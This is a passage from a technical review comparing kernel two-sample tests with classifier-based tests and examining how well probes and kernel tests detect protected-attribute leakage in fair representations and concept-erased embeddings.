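Using a kernel was not an advantage in itself. The Gaussian kernel, with its width optimized for power, was almost as good as the deep kernel on four physics measurements. On images it was worse than both classifier tests, because pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two images have similar content. A different kernel method, which compares the groups' average similarity to a few optimized reference points, detected the difference on CIFAR 58.8% of the time, more often than either classifier test.

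With 5,000 Higgs collisions, the test based on accuracy detected the difference more often than the test based on mean scores, by 14 percentage points, even though thresholding should reduce power. Each detection rate has a standard error of about 4 points, and the results vary between training runs, so this one comparison is weak evidence about thresholding.

The CIFAR experiment shows that an underpowered test can mislead. The team that collected CIFAR-10.1 used a test based on classifier accuracy to compare it with CIFAR-10 and found no difference. In the experiments of Liu, Xu and colleagues, such a test missed the difference more than half of the time, even with 1,000 training and 1,031 test images from each dataset. These rates do not quite measure power in the usual sense, because every repetition used all 2,031 CIFAR-10.1 images and changed only the split and the comparison images.

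### Separating the kernel from the training objective

In the ablation experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues described earlier, the deep kernel helped on average only when the network was also trained to maximize J, the ratio that determines a kernel test's power. This pattern was less consistent on individual datasets.

| Data (sample size) | Accuracy, classifier training | Mean score, classifier training | Mean score, trained for J | Deep kernel, classifier training | Deep kernel, trained for J |
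|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob (360) | 83.5% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Two-cluster mixtures (4,000) | 47.2% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 30.2% | 65.9% |
| Higgs (3,000) | 25.7% | 39.9% | 29.5% | 38.4% | 40.3% |
| MNIST (400) | 64.6% | 70.6% | 93.5% | 80.3% | 99.6% |

Each sample from the mixtures in the second row has ten entries, and P and Q differ only in how two of those entries vary together. On these mixtures, a deep kernel on features from an ordinary classifier had about half the power of the classifier's own mean score. On MNIST, most of the gain came from changing the training objective. Training for J raised the mean score's power from 70.6% to 93.5%, and switching to the deep kernel added another 6 points. On Higgs, however, training for J lowered the mean score's power by 10 points.

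In theory, the two ways of training a mean score should give nearly the same test. In *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, Kübler and colleagues show that J equals the signal-to-noise ratio of the kernel's own witness function divided by √2. Maximizing J for a mean score therefore maximizes the signal-to-noise ratio. As described earlier, the function that an ordinary classifier approaches with enough data also has the highest ratio. The large gap on MNIST must then come mostly from what a network learns from a few hundred images. Logits may also contribute, because they give extreme images a very large weight when the groups are easy to separate.

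### A benchmark with the opposite result

In *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, Kübler and colleagues challenge the conclusion that kernels are better. On Blob and Higgs, they found that simple tests that compare mean scores could outperform the deep kernel if the score function was well tuned. The automatically tuned test did best on Blob, and one with settings chosen by cross-validation did best on Higgs.

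They then ran a much broader benchmark, taken from earlier research on detecting changes in data. P is a set of ordinary images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, and Q is a set in which some images have changed. The changes include random noise, rotation and zoom, small manipulations designed to fool a classifier, and the removal of images from one category. They affect 10%, 50% or 100% of the second sample. Each dataset has 33 such settings, and the team ran each one five times, for a total of 330 runs at every sample size.

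The table gives the average share of runs in which each test rejected P = Q. The sample size is the number of images per group before splitting, so 1,000 means 500 for training and 500 for testing. The last column interpolates between the sample sizes in the benchmark.

| Test | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Images per group for 50% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned witness, squared loss | 24% | 46% | 67% | 87% | 200 |
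| Tuned classifier, probabilities | 19% | 46% | 67% | 87% | 170 |
| Tuned classifier, yes/no answers | 14% | 43% | 59% | 86% | 350 |
| Fixed classifier, yes/no answers | 3% | 21% | 51% | 67% | 940 |
| Several simple kernels | 28% | 43% | 58% | 79% | 400 |
| Deep kernel | 19% | 36% | 56% | 65% | 630 |

Kübler and colleagues write that their tuned witness function did better than both kernel tests except with very small samples. The deep kernel had less power than the witness function at every size from 20 images upwards, and it needed about three times as many images to reach an average power of 50%. The test with several simple kernels had more power than the witness function with 10, 20 and 50 images. This test needs no training set because it uses a fixed list of kernels and adjusts its threshold to account for trying all of them.

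The second and third rows use the same trained classifiers, so any difference between them comes from thresholding rather than from separate training runs. Using yes/no answers instead of probabilities lowered the average power by 8 points at 1,000 images. At 10,000 images it lowered power by only 1 point, probably because most of the shifts were easy to detect either way at that sample size.

Tuning the classifier affected power more than thresholding its outputs did. The tests in the third and fourth rows both used yes/no answers, but one chose its classifier automatically for each dataset and the other used the same network architecture throughout. With 100 images, the tuned classifier had 43% power and the fixed one had 21%. Keeping the probabilities instead of converting them to yes/no answers added only 3 more percentage points.

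### Why the rankings differ

In both benchmarks, the deep kernel mostly had more power than classifier accuracy when neither was tuned for the dataset. In the benchmark of Kübler and colleagues, the deep kernel led by 15 points with 100 images and 5 points with 1,000, but was slightly behind with 10,000. Classifier accuracy had more power when an automatic tool chose the classifier.

This fits the theory. The same paper shows that, for large samples, the best possible kernel is

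k(x, y) = h*(x) h*(y),

where h* is the ideal witness function. With this kernel, the kernel test is a test of mean scores, so a deep kernel can have an advantage only where a real witness function falls short of h*. Better tuning leaves less room for that advantage.

*A Witness Two-Sample Test* also reports a more direct comparison. Kübler and colleagues took a kernel optimized on the training data and computed its witness function either from the test vectors, as in the usual kernel test, or from the training vectors. Using the training vectors gave more power on the datasets used by Liu, Xu and colleagues. The kernel was the same, so the difference must come from which vectors the witness function was learned from.

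The shift benchmark compares a witness function with a deep kernel that was tuned less thoroughly. The team ran the deep kernel with the architectures and settings that Liu, Xu and colleagues had chosen for their own MNIST and CIFAR experiments. The automatic tool used to train the witness function could try different models on each new dataset and combine the best ones. No comparable tool existed for kernels, so the comparison is realistic for an auditor who wants to use either method without much work, but it does not show how well a deep kernel would do with equally thorough tuning.

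The experiments also tested different kinds of difference. For images, Liu, Xu and colleagues based their network on one designed to distinguish real images from generated ones, which is the task in their MNIST experiment. The shift benchmark includes many weaker and less visible differences. When only 10% of the second sample has changed, the total variation distance is at most 0.1, so no classifier can have a balanced accuracy above 55%.

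Even for one method, the type of shift can matter more than the sample size. Kübler and colleagues also trained their witness function on the ten output probabilities of an image classifier instead of on the pixels. With 100 images per group, this raised the power to detect the removal of one category from 50% to 77%. But with 1,000 images, it lowered the power to detect weak random noise from 63% to 3%, because the noise barely changes the classifier's outputs. Averaging over all shifts hides both effects, and a benchmark with more noise or more missing categories would have ranked the two versions differently.

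With 1,000 images, an even simpler method had the highest average power of any in the benchmark, at 70%. It uses a classical test to compare each of those ten output probabilities separately, then adjusts for running ten tests. It benefits from an image classifier already trained on at least 40,000 labelled images. With 10,000 images, the tuned witness function again had higher average power.

Neither benchmark used representations trained to hide a protected attribute. Such representations are vectors of numbers, so they suit the automatic tool of Kübler and colleagues, which was designed for tables, better than images do. But both benchmarks predate the newer kernel tests described earlier, such as the jointly learned kernels of Zhou and colleagues (2025) and the correction for unequal groups by Wei and colleagues (2025). Those tests improve on the deep kernel in the papers that introduced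 them, but those results don't show whether they would also beat a well-tuned witness function on the same data.

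## Fair representations checked with both measures

Deka and Sutherland trained representations to hide a protected attribute, then checked them with probes and a learned-kernel test. The probes were no more accurate than always guessing the majority class, while the kernel test was much more sensitive to the remaining leakage. The two checks also differed in other ways, so it is hard to say how much of this contrast comes from the kernel. In a 2026 study of language-model vectors, though, a kernel test seems to have been less sensitive than probing.

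### Training an encoder to defeat a kernel test

Deep kernel training optimizes a kernel to give a two-sample test high power. Deka and Sutherland's method, MMD-B-Fair, instead trains an encoder so that a test comparing women with men has low power. An encoder that gave everyone the same vector would achieve this, so the method also trains the encoder to give high power to a test comparing people with high and low incomes.

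The simplest objective, the income test's J minus the sex test's J, balances the two goals badly. Here J = MMD²/σ is the ratio that determines a test's power in large samples. Once the income test's power is near 100%, raising its J further barely increases power, yet the objective rewards this as much as an equal reduction in the sex test's J. Using power in place of J puts both goals on the same scale.

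Minimizing the kernel test's power is harder than maximizing it because of the rejection threshold r. In the power formula, Φ[√n × J − r/(√n × σ)], the term containing r shrinks as n grows, so researchers can usually ignore it when maximizing power. Minimizing power makes J small, so the threshold determines the result. Without the threshold term, the formula cannot give a power below Φ(0) = 50%, even if P = Q. For the four-code encoder with 500 women and 500 men, omitting this term raises the calculated power from 22% to 78%.

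Deka and Sutherland tried recomputing the threshold by permutation during training. This took perhaps a hundred times as many matrix operations as estimating MMD². It also rarely brought the power of the sex test below about 50%, because the threshold and the estimate came from the same vectors and depended strongly on each other. Using separate vectors for the threshold helped but halved the effective batch size.

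### Borrowing the formula of a block test

Their solution uses the power formula of a different test. A block test divides the vectors into b blocks, each with B women and B men, estimates MMD² in every block and averages the results. By the central limit theorem, this average approximately follows a normal distribution for large b, whether or not P = Q. The test can therefore always reject at 1.645 standard deviations above zero. If V_B is the variance of the estimate from one block, then

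power ≈ Φ[√b × MMD²/√V_B − 1.645].

For large blocks, V_B is approximately σ²/B. With n = bB vectors per group, the formula becomes

power ≈ Φ[√n × J − 1.645].

The threshold is now a constant, and the formula correctly gives 5% when J is zero. Training also needs only an estimate of J, which earlier work on deep kernels showed how to compute.

Deka and Sutherland don't need to run the block test. They estimate J from an ordinary training batch, without dividing it into blocks, and insert it into the formula. They can choose n separately from the batch size, so a batch of 32 can give a rough estimate of the power of a test with 2,000 vectors.

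The power formula can be inaccurate for a real block test. With the number of blocks set equal to the block size, 500 people of each sex give about 22 blocks of 22. On the four-code encoder, the formula gives a power of 19%, but a real block test would have a power of only about 7%, because the formula omits a part of the variance that dominates in small blocks. This matters little for training, since the power given by the formula still falls whenever J falls.

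The choice of n matters more. For the four-code encoder, the formula gives a power of 9% with 64 people per group and 46% with 2,000. Removing this leakage completely would lower the power to 5%, a drop of only 4 points if training used n = 64 but 41 points if it used n = 2,000. Training against a small test therefore rewards an encoder little for removing leakage that only a large test would detect.

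The full objective combines the power of the sex test, the power of the income test and the loss of a classifier that predicts income. In experiments on Adult, later classifiers could not predict income well from the representation when the classification loss was left out. Without the income test, fairness was slightly worse for the most accurate models. When Deka and Sutherland minimized a normalized MMD instead of power, this term outweighed the classifier's loss, and the representations were perfectly fair but income predictions were no better than chance.

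Because the two tests can use different people, training does not require anyone's sex and income together. One dataset could record sex and another income. (A second version of the method, for equalized odds, compares only people with the same outcome and does need both.)

### Why one kernel width is not enough

An encoder trained against a single Gaussian kernel could hide differences at a scale where that kernel is insensitive. When the width ℓ is much larger than the distances between vectors, the kernel is approximately

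k(x, y) ≈ 1 − ‖x − y‖²/(2ℓ²).

Inserting this into the definition of MMD² leaves

MMD² ≈ ‖mean of P − mean of Q‖²/ℓ².

When the kernel is wide relative to the spread of the vectors, the test compares little more than the two groups' means. An encoder could shrink all its vectors until a fixed kernel was that wide, make the means equal, and leave differences in spread or correlation almost untouched. A later user could undo the shrinking by multiplying the vectors by a constant.

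Ideally, no kernel should be able to tell the groups apart. Training would then alternate between finding the most powerful kernel and changing the encoder to reduce its power, much like adversarial training. Deka and Sutherland instead use a fixed grid of Gaussian kernels with different widths and minimize the power of the most powerful one. The grid makes it harder to hide information by rescaling, but all its kernels depend only on the distance between vectors. As the Blob data showed, such kernels can have low power at every width while a learned kernel has high power.

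### Probes at the majority rate

The experiments used three datasets. On Adult, the task was to predict income while hiding gender. On COMPAS, which contains criminal records of more than 5,000 people in Florida, the task was to predict reoffending within two years while hiding race. On Heritage Health, which contains insurance claims of more than 60,000 patients, the encoder had to keep information about an index of the patient's risk of death while hiding the patient's age at first claim. Deka and Sutherland varied the weight of the attribute-hiding term from 0 to 10,000 and averaged the results over ten training runs.

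The first check was to train neural-network probes to predict the protected attribute from the finished representations. For MMD-B-Fair, the probes' accuracy fell to the majority rate in the test data: 0.50 on Adult, 0.66 on COMPAS and 0.76 on Heritage Health. It also fell to the majority rate for sIPM, which penalizes another learned distance between the groups, although sIPM needed slightly stronger regularization. Probes recovered the attribute with 100% accuracy from representations trained with the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues, even under strong regularization, and from those trained with FCRL, which tries to limit mutual information.

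The second check used a Gaussian kernel on top of a one-layer network. Deka and Sutherland trained this kernel on the finished representations to maximize the test's power, then ran the two-sample test repeatedly on 64 samples at a time and counted the rejections. They conclude that two-sample tests are "far more sensitive measures of attribute leakage than classification accuracy". They plot the rejection rates against regularization strength but do not list the values.

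### An accuracy against a rejection rate

The comparison does not isolate the effect of using a kernel, because only the rejection rate accounts for chance. A direct comparison would convert the probe's accuracy into a p-value and run both tests on the same held-out vectors. With 64 vectors, an accuracy test rejects P = Q only when accuracy exceeds about 60%. With 10,000 balanced vectors, 50.8% is enough, so an accuracy that appears to lie on the 50% line of a chart could be significant.

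The unequal group sizes in COMPAS and Heritage Health make even a test of plain accuracy unreliable. Because of the majority-rate trap, the best possible plain accuracy can equal the majority rate while TV is as high as 0.48 on COMPAS and 0.68 on Heritage Health. The same problem could affect Adult, even though its test data contain equal numbers of women and men. Men make up about two thirds of the full dataset, and probes trained on data with that imbalance could predict "man" almost every time.

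Deka and Sutherland attribute the conflict to the test's ability to pool weak evidence from many people, but 64 samples allow little pooling. For two normal distributions with slightly different means, the best test of means with 64 vectors per group rejects half of the time when the means are about 0.29 standard deviations apart. The best classifier would then score 56%, or 58% if the 64 vectors include both groups. So if the learned kernel rejected often, a well-trained probe could probably have exceeded 50% balanced accuracy by several points.

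Another experiment in the paper gives a lower bound on leakage. Deka and Sutherland trained classifiers without a fairness constraint to predict five groups of medical conditions from the representations of encoders trained on Heritage Health. These conditions were not used to train the encoders. With the demographic parity version of MMD-B-Fair, positive prediction rates for the two age groups differed by 13 to 34 percentage points.

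A parity gap cannot exceed TV, so the gap of 34 points implies a TV of at least 0.34 and a best possible balanced accuracy of at least 67%. The largest gap for sIPM was 46 points, which implies a best possible balanced accuracy of at least 73%. If these encoders are among those on which probes scored only the majority rate of 76%, the probes missed substantial leakage that balanced accuracy could have revealed.

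A small parity gap does not imply that a representation hides the protected attribute. The five classifiers trained on FCRL's representations had gaps of at most 2.3 points, although probes could recover the attribute perfectly. Those classifiers predicted the medical conditions with only 54% to 69% accuracy, and the gaps measure only how those classifiers used Z.

The kernel check covers only the two versions of MMD-B-Fair. Deka and Sutherland argue that the test would have near-perfect power wherever probes already score well above chance, which makes it unnecessary for FCRL and the adversarial method. But sIPM also passed the probe check. A kernel test on its representations would have shown whether MMD-B-Fair removed more information or the two methods merely had similar probe results.

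### A kernel test after concept erasure

Concept erasure changes a representation so that it no longer reveals an attribute. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) report both probe accuracies and the rejection rates of a kernel test. They train an encoder to turn each vector from BERT, a language model, into a code of 512 numbers. A decoder reconstructs the original vector from this code and the attribute. Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, the code does not need to contain it, and training penalizes statistical dependence between the two.

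The penalty is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence between two variables. For two groups it is closely related to MMD. If π is the share of one group and the kernel on the attribute is 1 for two members of the same group and 0 otherwise, then

HSIC = 2π²(1 − π)² × MMD².

Shuffling the labels leaves π unchanged, so a permutation test based on HSIC gives the same decisions as one based on MMD if both use the same kernel on Z and matching estimates.

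HSIC has the same weakness as a single-width MMD test. Simai and colleagues prove that shrinking a representation by a constant factor can bring HSIC arbitrarily close to zero without removing any information. They therefore rescale every code to the same length during training and recompute the kernel width for each batch from the typical distance between its codes.

They then trained three kinds of probe on the codes: a four-layer neural network, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts a vector's group from the most similar training vectors. One dataset contains short biographies, with gender as the attribute. The other two contain tweets, with race labels inferred from dialect. The table gives plain accuracies.

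| Probe | Biographies | Tweets, mention task | Tweets, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |
| Majority rate | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |

The probes agreed to within 3 points on the biographies and 2 points on the sentiment data. On the mention data, where the groups are almost equal, measured leakage was 7 points with nearest neighbours and 3 with the neural network. An auditor who used only the neural network would have underestimated leakage there by more than half. Nearest neighbours had the highest accuracy on two datasets and the lowest on the third.

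Simai and colleagues evaluate each encoder with the strongest of three neural-network probes, which guards against a badly trained probe. But they train each encoder five times and report the run that best combines high task accuracy with low leakage. This probably makes leakage look somewhat smaller than in a typical run.

For the permutation test, they drew 20 non-overlapping samples of each size from held-out tweets and shuffled the labels 500 times per sample. The table shows how many of the 20 tests rejected independence at the 5% level.

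| Data | Vectors | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention task | Original BERT | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mention task | After erasure | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Sentiment task | Original BERT | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sentiment task | After erasure | 0 | 4 | 10 |

An audit with only 1,000 tweets would have found no evidence of leakage on either task. Twenty failures to reject independence are still compatible with power of up to about 14%, and the same test rejected independence at least half the time with 5,000 tweets.

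On the mention data, the probes appear to have been more sensitive than the kernel test. If the nearest-neighbour probe's true accuracy is 57.3%, an accuracy test on 1,000 held-out tweets would have power above 99%. Even the neural network's 52.9% would give power above 50%. The kernel test never rejected the null hypothesis at that sample size. With 5,000 tweets, it rejected 65% of the time, while a test of the neural network's accuracy would have power of about 99%.

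These calculations count only test data. The probes also learned from a separate training set, while the kernel test used an untrained Gaussian kernel. The encoder had learned to minimize HSIC with a Gaussian kernel too, so testing it with one resembles testing an adversarially trained encoder with its own adversary. Deka and Sutherland avoided part of this problem by training a new kernel for their check, and the same could be done with the erased tweets.

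Dependence did fall sharply. On the mention data, held-out HSIC was at least 84 times lower for the erased codes than for the original BERT vectors. When leakage is weak, the number of vectors a kernel test needs is roughly proportional to 1/MMD². The erased codes need about 4,000 tweets for a power of 50%, so the original vectors would have needed only about 50.

### Dependence on a speaker's voice

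*What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* also combines probes with a measure of dependence, but that measure compares each audio vector with a speaker-recognition model's vector for the same clip instead of using the protected attribute. The audit reduces each vector to ten numbers, finds the five most strongly correlated pairs of combinations of those numbers and estimates the mutual information within each pair. To assess significance, it shuffles the speaker vectors among the clips 100 times.

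| Audio model | Mean correlation | Mean mutual information | Speaker probe | Gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 0.73 | 0.45 | 72% | 100% |
| PANNs | 0.67 | 0.33 | 52% | 83% |
| AST | 0.65 | 0.28 | 51% | 88% |
| YAMNet | 0.65 | 0.26 | 43% | 73% |

The dependence measures and the speaker probe rank the four models in the same order. Random guessing among the five speakers would give 20% accuracy. The gender probe reverses the order of PANNs and AST, which is unsurprising because a voice carries much more information than gender. The 100 clips from five people are too few to establish the order of the two middle models anyway.

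The method searches for the strongest correlations, so they need to be compared with chance. For two unrelated sets of ten numbers and 100 independent clips, the average of the five highest correlations would be about 0.4. Shuffling provides this baseline, which makes a value of 0.65 less impressive than it would be if the baseline were zero.

### When probes disagree

Other 2026 audits use probes for their main leakage results. In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) train a network to divide its representation into two parts. One part predicts the outcome, while the other collects information about the protected attribute and is not used for prediction. They use HSIC as a training penalty to reduce dependence in the part used for prediction. To check for leakage, they train linear and neural-network probes on that part and measure balanced accuracy.

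On four tasks with vectors from CLIP, a pretrained image model, the linear probes predicted gender with 50% to 64% accuracy, while the neural networks reached 89% to 97% on the same vectors. An auditor who used only a linear probe could have concluded that almost no leakage remained.

The method's fairness guarantee uses HSIC with a linear kernel to bound a version of the demographic parity gap for classifiers whose last layer is linear. Like a linear probe, HSIC with that kernel cannot detect any difference that leaves the groups' means equal, so the bound can be zero while a neural network still recovers the attribute.

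Shkabrii and colleagues also retrained MMD-B-Fair on Adult. The table compares it with FairSplit and an ordinary network. The last column is the parity gap of each model's own income classifier.

| Method | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.7% | 79.1% | 19.4 points |
| MMD-B-Fair | 68.9% | 79.3% | 3.7 points |
| FairSplit | 60.5% | 78.5% | 1.0 point |

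FairSplit appears to have removed much of the information about gender when measured with the linear probe, but neither method removed a noticeable amount when measured with the neural network. An accuracy of 78.5% implies a TV of at least 0.57, so someone else could build a predictor on FairSplit's representation with a parity gap of 57 points. The gap of 1 point applies only to the classifier trained with the representation.

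The result for MMD-B-Fair does not contradict the original experiments, in which probes on Adult scored 50%. Shkabrii and colleagues considered only settings that kept at least 95% of the ordinary network's predictive performance, and chose a regularization weight of 0.5, whereas Deka and Sutherland used weights up to 10,000. The two papers also used different test data and probes. Leakage can therefore vary between MMD-B-Fair encoders, and an audit has to examine the one that a data owner intends to release.

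A more flexible probe does not always score higher. In their audit of hospital notes, Liu and colleagues trained linear and neural-network probes to predict race from several averaged vectors. The linear probes scored about 32% and the neural networks between 27% and 33%, where guessing would score 20%. A neural network can represent any linear classifier, so a lower score must come from its training.

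On the vector that Liu and colleagues tried to clean, the neural network scored 20.6% and the linear probe 20.3%, both consistent with guessing. Two runs that they trained for longer show that comparisons near chance can be unreliable. The linear probe's accuracy was slightly higher without adversarial training (23.0%) than with it (22.7%), while the neural network's was lower without it (21.9%) than with it (22.8%). Each accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so neither probe establishes which run leaked more.

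They also tried removing race information from the finished vectors with a linear transformation. Afterwards the linear probe scored 20.5% and the neural network 21.2%. They treat the second result as a sign of remaining nonlinear leakage, but it is just below the 21.3% needed for significance with 2,500 test cases.

An experiment by Simai and colleagues shows that probes can miss information. To hide whether a prompt was toxic, they used MiMiC, an invertible transformation that matches the means and covariances of the two groups. New probes recovered toxicity from the transformed vectors with 71.3% accuracy, which rose to 84.9% after the team reversed the transformation. Reversing it doesn't change the information in the vectors, so TV and the best possible accuracy were the same both times, and the difference of nearly 14 points came entirely from what the probes learned.

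## Leakage overall and leakage within each outcome class

The probes and kernel tests described so far mostly compared all the women in a dataset with all the men. Comparing other groups can give a different result for the same vectors. For example, an auditor could compare only the women who earn more than $50,000 with the men who do. Some representations show no difference between women and men overall but a large difference within an income class, and others show the reverse.

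### Two comparisons and two fairness criteria

Let Y be the outcome that later models are trained to predict, here high or low income. P and Q are still the distributions of Z among all women and all men. Let P₁ and Q₁ be the distributions among high-earning women and men, and P₀ and Q₀ the distributions among low-earning women and men. The representation has overall leakage if P ≠ Q. It has within-class leakage if P₁ ≠ Q₁ or P₀ ≠ Q₀.

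Overall leakage limits demographic parity, as explained earlier. Within-class leakage does the same for equalized odds, a criterion from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A predictor satisfies equalized odds if its predictions are independent of the protected attribute among people with the same outcome. For a yes/no predictor, two rates have to be the same for women and men:

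- the true positive rate, which is the share of high earners who get a yes
- the false positive rate, which is the share of low earners who get a yes.

Equal opportunity, a weaker criterion from the same paper, requires only equal true positive rates.

The argument that linked TV to the parity gap also works within each outcome class. The TV between P₁ and Q₁ is the largest gap in true positive rates that any yes/no predictor on Z can have, and the TV between P₀ and Q₀ is the largest gap in false positive rates. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* proves that if both TVs are zero, every predictor on Z satisfies equalized odds.

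Hardt and colleagues had two objections to demographic parity. It rules out even a perfect predictor when the true outcome rates differ between groups. It also allows a lender to approve qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match.

### Equal overall but different in each class

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 women, 200 of them high earners, and 1,000 men, 600 of them high earners. An encoder gives each person code 0 or code 1.

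| | Women with code 1 | Men with code 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| High earners | 200 of 200 (100%) | 400 of 600 (67%) |
| Low earners | 200 of 800 (25%) | 0 of 400 (0%) |

If these shares hold in the population, then P = Q, and neither a probe nor a kernel test can detect a difference, however much data the auditor collects. But TV is 0.33 among high earners and 0.25 among low earners, so the best probes within those classes have balanced accuracies of 66.7% and 62.5%. In a sample of this size, each difference is more than nine standard errors.

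A lender who approves everyone with code 1 satisfies demographic parity exactly. But the lender rejects a third of the high-earning men and none of the high-earning women, and approves a quarter of the low-earning women and none of the low-earning men. Comparing total error rates would not reveal the problem either, because the lender misjudges 20% of men and 20% of women.

The example also matters for privacy, because a recipient who knows that someone with code 1 is a low earner can be certain that she is a woman, even though Z alone gives no information about a person's sex.

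A second encoder gives code 1 to 90% of high earners and 10% of low earners, regardless of sex, so it has no within-class leakage. But 26% of the women and 58% of the men have code 1. The overall TV is therefore 0.32, and a probe can reach a balanced accuracy of 66%.

With these outcome rates, no useful encoder can avoid both kinds of leakage. Let π_P and π_Q be the shares of high earners among women and men. If P₁ = Q₁ and P₀ = Q₀, then

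P − Q = (π_P − π_Q)(P₁ − P₀).

This is zero only if the outcome rates are equal or if Z has the same distribution for high and low earners, in which case it cannot help to predict income. Taking the largest difference over all sets of vectors gives

TV(P, Q) = |π_P − π_Q| × TV(P₁, P₀).

If Z leaks nothing about the protected attribute within each outcome class, the parity gap of any predictor on Z is at most the difference in outcome rates between groups, which is also the gap of a perfect predictor. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* proves this limit and uses it to argue for training one adversary per outcome class instead of a single adversary for all the data.

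### The two kinds of leakage in real data

In September 2026, Parikh and colleagues measured both kinds of leakage on seven prediction tasks. Five used tabular datasets, which were Adult, a Dutch census (predicting a high-level occupation), Taiwanese credit records (default), COMPAS (reoffending) and a set of US communities (a high rate of violent crime). The other two were to detect edema (a build-up of fluid) and an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. The protected attribute was race for COMPAS, the share of Black residents for the communities, and sex for the rest.

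The team widened the gap in outcome rates by removing half of the positive cases from the group with the lower rate. In the Dutch training data, this left 20% of women and 62% of men with a high-level occupation, close to the rates in the example above. In Adult, 6% of women and 31% of men were high earners.

The team then trained encoders with fair normalizing flows, a method from Balunović and colleagues that estimates each group's density and brings the two distributions of Z together. One version aligned P with Q, and the other aligned the groups within each outcome class. The probes were logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees (which add up many small decision trees) and three neural networks, all trained on data the encoder had not used. For each representation, the team reported the highest AUC among the probes.

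Each arrow in the table shows the change from an ordinary network to one with overall alignment. The last column gives the equalized-odds gap (the difference in error rates between groups) for a network with within-class alignment instead.

| Data | Best AUC, everyone | Best AUC, within classes | Equalized-odds gap, points | Gap after within-class alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.93 → 0.58 | 0.99 → 0.85 | 28 → 40 | 8 |
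| Dutch census | 0.77 → 0.52 | 0.77 → 0.79 | 5 → 31 | 3 |
| Communities | 0.79 → 0.55 | 0.66 → 0.73 | 20 → 28 | 28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.63 → 0.52 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 8 → 14 | 1 |
| COMPAS | 0.68 → 0.56 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 15 → 11 | 4 |
| Edema | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.98 → 0.63 | 10 → 5 | 2 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.98 → 0.64 | 0.98 → 0.65 | 9 → 5 | 1 |

An auditor who compared all the women in the Dutch census with all the men would have found an AUC of 0.52 and might not have tested further. Among people with the same outcome, the AUC was 0.79, slightly higher than before the alignment. With the original Dutch outcome rates, the within-class AUC was still 0.76 and the equalized-odds gap was 27 points, so removing positive cases did not cause this result.

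Overall alignment increased the equalized-odds gap on four tasks and reduced it on three. The difference in outcome rates does not explain whether the gap rose or fell. The gap fell on COMPAS, where outcome rates differed by 30 points, and rose on the credit data, where they differed by 13.

The result also depends on the cutoff for a positive prediction. The table uses the cutoff that maximizes the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on validation data. With a cutoff of 0.5, overall alignment increased the gap only on the Dutch data. On Adult, it reduced the gap from 39 points to 6 because the aligned model predicted a high income for very few people of either sex.

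The within-class result for Adult is less certain than the others. A table of individual runs in the appendix gives AUCs of 0.78 to 0.83 and gaps of 41 to 48 points. These cannot average to the AUC of 0.55 and gap of 8 points in the main table, although other tables in the appendix match the main one. The communities dataset has only 400 test records, and its gap varied widely between runs.

### How removing group information can create bias

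Parikh and colleagues conclude that removing demographic information is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness. When outcome rates differ between groups, features that predict the outcome also reveal something about the group. Aligning the groups overall requires removing that information or offsetting it by treating similar people in different groups differently. The first encoder offsets it by always giving high-earning women code 1 but giving it to high-earning men only two thirds of the time.

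The codes then mean different things for women and men. All the men with code 1 are high earners, but only half the women with code 1 are. On the Dutch data, overall alignment increased the corresponding gap, in the share of positive predictions that were correct, from 27 points to 63. It also reduced the AUC for the prediction task by 0.07 to 0.19 on the tabular datasets, while within-class alignment reduced it by at most 0.03.

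Even after within-class alignment, the same code can mean different things for men and women. With the second encoder, 93% of the men with code 1 are high earners, compared with 69% of the women with that code. Within-class alignment can also erase real differences between people with the same outcome. If men with a disease tend to be more severely ill than women with it, a representation that records severity will leak sex among patients with the disease. Aligning the groups would give the same vector to patients whose illness differs in severity.

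### When removing group information helps

Ordinary networks often encode the protected attribute far more strongly than the task requires. On the X-ray tasks, overall alignment reduced the best probe's AUC for sex from 0.98 to about 0.63 and halved the equalized-odds gap, while the AUC for detecting the disease fell by only 0.01. Parikh and colleagues accept that removing this excess information is useful, and suspect that earlier studies found benefits from invariance because the methods they used removed only part of the information. In Parikh and colleagues' own X-ray experiments, probes still predicted sex with an AUC of about 0.95 after two popular adversarial methods had been applied.

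The results of Shkabrii and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained eight fairness methods to predict whether a celebrity's photograph has the label "attractive". Photographs of women and men differ by 40 points in how often they have this label, but by 53 points in how often an ordinary network predicts it. All eight methods reduced both the parity gap and the equalized-odds gap. On Adult, the ordinary network's parity gap was 19.4 points, close to the 19.8-point difference in outcome rates. All eight methods reduced the parity gap, but seven of them increased the equalized-odds gap. MMD-B-Fair, for instance, increased it from 18 points to 27.

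The exception was FairSplit, with a parity gap of 1.0 point and an equalized-odds gap of 8.3. For a predictor that satisfies equalized odds exactly,

parity gap = difference in outcome rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

A parity gap near zero on Adult therefore requires the true and false positive rates to be almost equal. Even allowing for the remaining 8.3 points, FairSplit's true positive rate could have exceeded its false positive rate by at most about 20 points on average. At this cutoff, its classifier was about as fair as reported but not very good at telling high earners from low earners.

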